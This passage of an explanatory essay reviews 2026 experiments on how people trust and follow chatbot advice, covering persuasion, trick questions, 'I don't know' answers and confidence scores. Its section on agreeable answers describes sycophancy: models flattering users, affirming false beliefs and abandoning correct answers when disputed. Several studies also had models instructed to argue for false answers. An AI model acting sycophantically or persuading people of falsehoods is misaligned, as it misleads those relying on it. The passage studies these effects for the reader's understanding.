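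For the matrix result, a reader has to check what the proof assumes and whether the formal definition allows every method that mathematicians would normally count. A lower bound that covered only some methods would be much weaker, and researchers could still be right to hope for 2. Lean lets authors use placeholders for missing steps. It can list the assumptions behind a finished theorem, but someone has to read the list. These checks need an expert but usually take far less time than reading the proof. A second, independently written checker can guard against a fault in Lean.

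Even a correct statement may not answer the question someone is asking. The exponent describes how the work grows as matrices become very large, but it leaves out the constant factor, which can make a method with a lower exponent slower at every size anyone uses. An engineer choosing software would still have to time the new method against the old one.

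## Chatbots: wrong answers that do not look wrong

Few chatbot answers come with a proof that a program can check. Chatbots give reasons in fluent prose, and a user who asks why or raises an objection will nearly always get a reply. A child-protection screener, by contrast, saw a number from 1 to 20 and had to work out what was behind it.

People accept a surprising claim more readily when it comes with reasons, and sometimes they are right to. But the language model behind a chatbot can also produce a plausible argument for a false answer. A convincing argument is good evidence only if true answers convince people much more often than false ones do.

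### Five conversations with an adviser

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked people 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, each with two possible answers. People got about half of the questions right and rated their confidence in each answer.

Each person then discussed five of the questions, for up to five minutes each, with an "advisor" that was really a language model. Jones and colleagues told the model which answer to argue for and allowed it to make false statements. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant.

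In the first experiment, 123 students saw the correct answer after each conversation, while the 128 students in the second did not. The fifth question was one the students felt unsure about, and the assistant was right about it for roughly half of them. A third experiment randomly assigned people to get feedback or not. This time the fifth question was the one each person had answered correctly with the most confidence, so the assistant always argued for the wrong answer.

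| The assistant's record so far | Unsure, with feedback | Unsure, no feedback | Confident and right, with feedback | Confident and right, no feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 95% | 90% | 67% | 38% |
| Right half the time | 80% | 88% | – | – |
| Never right | 61% | 89% | 21% | 48% |

*Share of people who adopted the assistant's answer in the fifth conversation. The last two columns come from the third experiment, which had no half-right assistant.*

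Without feedback, the assistant's record made no detectable difference. Even the gap between 38% and 48% could easily be due to chance.

By the break-even rule, the 67% who gave up a right answer for a wrong one were sensible to follow the assistant. They had just learned that it was right on all four earlier questions, and that they themselves had been wrong on two of them despite feeling confident.

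The 61% is harder to defend. When a question has only two answers, an adviser that is always wrong is as useful as one that is always right, because people can pick the other answer. Participants had noticed the problem and rated this assistant's reliability at 2.5 out of 7, but most adopted its answer anyway, perhaps because they had so little idea which answer was right.

The design also prevented people from judging the assistant by how often it agreed with them. It agreed with each person on two of the first four questions, whether it was always right or always wrong. Jones and colleagues cite earlier research in which people could judge simpler advisers without feedback, partly by how often the advisers agreed with them. Someone who asks a chatbot about a subject she knows well may therefore judge its answers better than these students did.

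People trusted the assistant before they had seen how accurate it was. A fourth experiment compared a newer model with human advisers, who were other participants given the same instructions. The first time people disagreed with their adviser, the model persuaded 83% of them and the human advisers persuaded 50%. On the last question, the model persuaded 55% of people if half its earlier answers had been right and 90% if all of them had. For the human advisers, the figures were 45% and 51%, a difference that could be due to chance. Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in these systems starts high and falls only when people see the mistakes.

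### Why the truth helped only against confident people

In the first experiment, the assistant persuaded 76% of people on the last question when it argued for the right answer and 82% when it argued for the wrong one. That difference could be due to chance, but it is no evidence that the right answer was easier to argue for.

Jones and colleagues then pooled 677 disagreements from all four experiments and found that the truth did help, depending on how confident people had been on a scale from 0 (a pure guess) to 100 (certainty).

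| Person's starting confidence | Assistant argues for the truth | Assistant argues for a falsehood |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 83% | 82% |
| 90 | 77% | 60% |

*Predicted share of people who adopt the assistant's answer.*

Nearly all of the change comes from people who were initially right. People who are confident and right often know why they are right and can find the faulty step in a false argument, while people who are unsure don't know enough to fault either argument.

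People also needed to hear the argument to find its faults. In the third experiment, among people who got no feedback, the assistant persuaded them in 81% of disagreements over the first four questions when it argued for the truth and 48% when it argued for a falsehood. Other participants saw only a one-line message giving the supposedly correct answer, which changed 25% of minds when it was true and 32% when it was false. Conversation made the assistant more persuasive in both cases, but it also helped these mostly confident people tell true answers from false ones.

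Some falsehoods were hard to defend. One question was when a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day reaches half its day-10 size. The answer is day 9, which anyone can check by doubling once. When the assistant had to argue for day 5, it conceded in 54% of conversations. It never conceded on 11 of the 30 questions.

Feeling convinced by a claim is weak evidence that it is true. On the last question of the fourth experiment, the model's arguments convinced 78% of people when they supported a true answer and 63% when they supported a false one. If half the model's claims are true, someone it has convinced should put the chance that it is right at 78/(78 + 63), or 55%. The human advisers convinced 65% and 33%, which gives 66%. They convinced the fewest people, 26%, when they had to defend a false answer that they themselves believed was false.

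People who rated themselves as more expert were no harder to persuade, though those who enjoy effortful thinking were slightly harder to persuade. Assistants whose first message flattered the person were more likely to persuade them. Jones and colleagues didn't assign flattery at random, so it may not have caused the difference.

### Trick questions

Jones and colleagues had everyone talk to an assistant instructed to persuade. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) let people decide whether to ask an assistant. Each of their seven questions had a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known question of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

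In the first of three experiments, 121 people worked alone and 238 could open a chatbot beside each question. Shaw and Nave had set the chatbot to give the right answer on some questions and the tempting wrong one on others, each with a short explanation. People with access to the chatbot opened it on slightly more than half the questions.

| | Working alone | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
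| Answered correctly | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Followed the chatbot, if they opened it | – | 92.7% | 79.8% |

On questions like these, the correct advice is counter-intuitive, because the hunch is 10 cents and the answer is 5 cents. People still followed the chatbot's correct answers more often than its wrong ones, probably because they could check them, for example by adding a 5-cent ball and a $1.05 bat to get $1.10. *AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises five earlier studies with 731 participants, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem.

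The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% measures the chatbot's influence better than the 79.8% does, because many people would have given the tempting answer anyway. The 31.5% includes cases in which people didn't open the chatbot. If accuracy in those cases was the same as for people working alone, it fell by about 27 points when people did open the chatbot.

Access to the chatbot also raised average confidence from 65% to 77%, although about half its answers were wrong. People who received more wrong answers were not significantly less confident.

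### The disappearing "I don't know"

People who have no good answer can also decline to give one. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, ran five experiments with 3,132 participants to test whether AI advice changes how often people do this. They asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They chose details that online text rarely mentions and a language model that nearly always got them wrong.

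| When accuracy earned no money | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Declined to answer | 17% to 44% | 1% to 6% |
| Answered correctly | 27.5% | 9.2% |
| Average confidence, out of 100 | 30 | 76 |

*The ranges cover all five experiments. Only one experiment measured confidence.*

It made little difference whether people had to ask for the AI's answer or it appeared on the screen automatically. People with AI attempted more questions but got fewer right in total, so some must have replaced right answers with wrong ones, or never tried to remember the answer themselves.

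In three of the experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and could decline to answer at no cost. In one of these, people without AI got 27% of the questions right and 32% wrong, and declined the other 41%, so they lost about half a cent per question. People with AI got 16% right and 76% wrong, and declined 8%, so they lost 6 cents per question.

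### What deliberately chosen questions can show

These experiments show what people do when a chatbot is wrong, but they don't measure how often ordinary chatbots are wrong. Marcoccia and colleagues also tested three stronger models on the same questions. All three failed on one question but were often right on the other five, so people using them would have scored far above 9%.

Someone who can't remember a uniform should normally accept the answer of a chatbot that is usually right, and the participants couldn't see that these questions were different from the ones chatbots answer well. The results therefore don't show that the participants were foolish. Marcoccia and colleagues point out that nobody has yet tested whether "I don't know" answers drop as much when the AI is usually right.

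Shaw and Nave measured both correct and faulty advice, so their results allow a rough estimate of the overall effect. If the chatbot is right on a share *r* of questions, people with access to it will answer correctly on

71.0*r* + 31.5(1 − *r*)

percent of them. This exceeds the 45.8% that people managed alone once *r* is above about 36%. With a chatbot that is right 90% of the time, people would get 67% right. That is a large gain, but copying every answer would give them 90%, and they would fall short mainly because they often didn't ask. The same people who accept most of the wrong answers they see could therefore lose more through underreliance.

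The estimate assumes that people would use a better chatbot in the same way, but they might ask it more questions and check its answers less. It also counts every error equally, although a rare wrong answer about a medicine dose can matter more than many right answers about films.

### Agreeable answers

Chatbots also give wrong answers that please the user. Researchers use the term "sycophancy" for a model's tendency to flatter people and affirm their beliefs, even false ones.

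The usual explanation is that chatbots are trained on user approval. Developers show people two answers to the same request, record which one they prefer, and adjust the model to produce more answers of that kind. Suppose a user believes something false, and one answer corrects the belief while the other politely agrees with it. If people prefer the polite answer in 55 of 100 such pairs, the training pushes the model towards agreement, even though people preferred the correction in the other 45.

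Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, cite evidence that people often prefer well-written sycophantic answers, but they found that preference training wasn't the main source of sycophancy in three small open models. They tested each model after it had learned to predict text, after it had trained on example conversations, and after it had trained on preferences. In all nine comparisons (three models on three tests), the model was at least 92% as sycophantic before preference training as after it. Preference training increased sycophancy in four of the nine, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

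One of the models, Tülu 3, agreed with users' stated opinions 72% of the time before it was trained on example conversations, 85% afterwards and 92% after preference training. So preference training can add to an existing tendency to agree. The largest of these models is much smaller than the leading commercial ones, in which preference training could account for a different share of the tendency. Developers also choose the example conversations, and may choose agreeable ones.

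Sycophancy, whatever its cause, makes a chatbot's agreement less informative. Suppose a person answers yes/no questions correctly 60% of the time, a chatbot does so 90% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. A sycophantic version of the chatbot repeats the person's stated opinion half the time and otherwise answers as before.

| | Ordinary chatbot | Sycophantic chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| It agrees: chance that both are right | 93% | 72% |
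| It disagrees: chance that the chatbot is right | 86% | 86% |

*Worked example.*

The second row doesn't change, because this chatbot is biased only towards agreeing with the user. Welcome answers are therefore much weaker evidence, but surprising ones are as strong as before. A person can avoid much of the problem by asking the question before giving an opinion.

The same caution applies when a chatbot backs down. In one test that Yang and colleagues used, a user disputes a correct answer. The finished models switched to a wrong answer 43% to 68% of the time, so backing down is poor evidence that the user's objection was right.

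### Agreeing with the reasons

A chatbot can share a person's reasons and still recommend the opposite of what that person would choose. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, separated the two. They measured the values of 121 people with a questionnaire, then showed each of them eight everyday dilemmas with replies from three AI advisers. In one dilemma, a parent must choose between a promotion and more time with the children. For someone who puts family first, the replies might be:

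- Keep the family time, because being there is how you care for them.
- Keep the family time, because it leaves you free for a bigger job later.
- Take the promotion, because the money is how you will care for them.

When choosing whom to ask for advice, people most often picked the adviser that had the same reasons as they did but made the opposite decision. It received 40% of choices, 10 percentage points more than the adviser that made the same decision for different reasons and 8 points more than the one that matched them on both.

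This preference weakened when people imagined using the advisers for new tasks. People also became warier as the adviser's role grew. They rejected all three advisers in 12% of choices when they would consult one, and in 38% when the adviser would act for them.

These dilemmas have no right answers, so the experiment measured preference, not accuracy. Park and colleagues also inferred each person's favoured decision from the questionnaire, and some people may have favoured the other option. Still, the experiment suggests that people can welcome a recommendation they didn't expect if its reasons appeal to what they care about. A flattering chatbot could take advantage of this even if it never agreed with their conclusions.

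### Learning to read a confidence score

Another way to warn people that an answer may be wrong is to show how confident the system is. These confidence scores are often too high, but people might learn to correct for that. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, tested this with 200 people and a simpler system than a chatbot. On each of 50 trials, participants saw moving dots, an AI's claim about which colour had the most dots, and the AI's confidence. They then judged whether the AI was right and immediately found out whether it was.

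The colours had equal numbers of dots, so people could beat chance only by learning what the scores meant. The AI was right half the time in every group.

| Confidence scores | Correct judgements, first ten trials | Correct judgements, last ten trials |
|---|---|---|
| Centred correctly | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (high when wrong) | 42% | 69% |

People learned to correct scores that were too high about as well as scores that were too low. With reversed scores, 44% of participants never learned the pattern, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups.

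Li and Steyvers describe the learning with a formula. If the AI reports confidence *c*, the person believes that it is right with probability *v*, where

log[*v*/(1 − *v*)] = *b* + *w* × log[*c*/(1 − *c*)]

*b* is a person's general trust in the AI, and *w* is how strongly they respond to its scores. On average, people started with *b* = 0.60 and *w* = 0.69, so they took a score of 50% to mean 65% and a score of 90% to mean about 89%. After each trial, the model adjusts both numbers in proportion to how surprising the result was. People who mastered the reversed scores ended with a *w* of about −2.

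The task was easier than judging a chatbot, because the scores for right and wrong answers barely overlapped. Someone who understood the scores perfectly could have judged the AI correctly 97% of the time. A score that is always 20 points too high is easy to correct, but no correction will help if right and wrong answers get about the same scores.

When a human team and an AI disagreed in the quiz tournament described in *AI, Take the Wheel*, using the AI's confidence to choose between their answers worked little better than chance. The AIs also gave written explanations, and teams were 12% more likely to abandon a wrong answer if the explanation cited specific clues from the question. But teams also trusted features such as quotations, which weren't the best predictors of whether an AI was right.

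### Comparing the remedies

A good remedy makes people reject more wrong advice without also rejecting more correct advice. Few experiments measure both.

| Remedy | Effect when the advice was wrong | Effect when the advice was right |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback, after an assistant had never been right (Jones and colleagues) | Adopted it: 48% → 21% | Not measured separately |
| Payment for accuracy (Marcoccia and colleagues) | Answered correctly: 7–11% → 14–17% | Not tested |
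| Payment and feedback together (Shaw and Nave) | Rejected it: 20% → 42% | Followed it: 88% → 92% |
| Practice with well-centred confidence scores, with feedback (Li and Steyvers) | Accepted it: 48% → 18% | Accepted it: 72% → 90% |

*The last row compares early and late trials. The others compare people without and with the remedy.*

Payment and feedback together improved both kinds of decision with a real chatbot. The 450 people in that experiment got either both or neither, so we can't tell which mattered more. Even with both, people got only 46% of questions right when a chatbot was available and wrong, compared with 64% when they had no chatbot.

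Payment alone seems to work partly by making people consult the AI less often. In one of the film experiments, those who could win or lose money asked it about 4.5 of the six questions on average, compared with 5.3 for the others. This helped because the advice was nearly always wrong. People decide whether to ask before they see the answer, so with an ordinary chatbot the same caution would make them miss correct advice too.

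Feedback can also lead people to reject correct advice. The assistant that had always been wrong until then was right about half the time on the questions people were unsure about. On those questions, feedback reduced the share who adopted its answer from 89% to 61%. Rejecting the answer was reasonable given the assistant's record, but some people missed a correct answer as a result.

Getting any feedback is the larger difficulty, as it is in parole and child protection, because people mostly ask chatbots about things they don't know. A person can test a chatbot with questions she already knows the answers to, but a chatbot that does well on those may still do badly on others.

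Requiring people to answer before they see the advice needs no feedback. Buçinca and colleagues tested designs of this kind, known as cognitive forcing, in 2021. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), such designs reduced overreliance more than ordinary explanations did, but people often found the most effective ones frustrating or cumbersome. *AI Watchdog* reports that in a later test, three forcing methods failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations on 373 people judging whether psychiatric patients would become violent. The methods were particularly ineffective among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking.

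Answering first can also make correct advice harder to accept. Every team in the quiz tournament had to agree on an answer before seeing its two AIs' answers. When the team's first answer was wrong and one AI gave the same answer, teams failed to adopt a correct suggestion 64.5% of the time. Every team answered first, so nobody knows how much doing so contributed to these failures. With a chatbot, writing the first answer on paper is probably safer than typing it into the chat, where a sycophantic model could agree with it.
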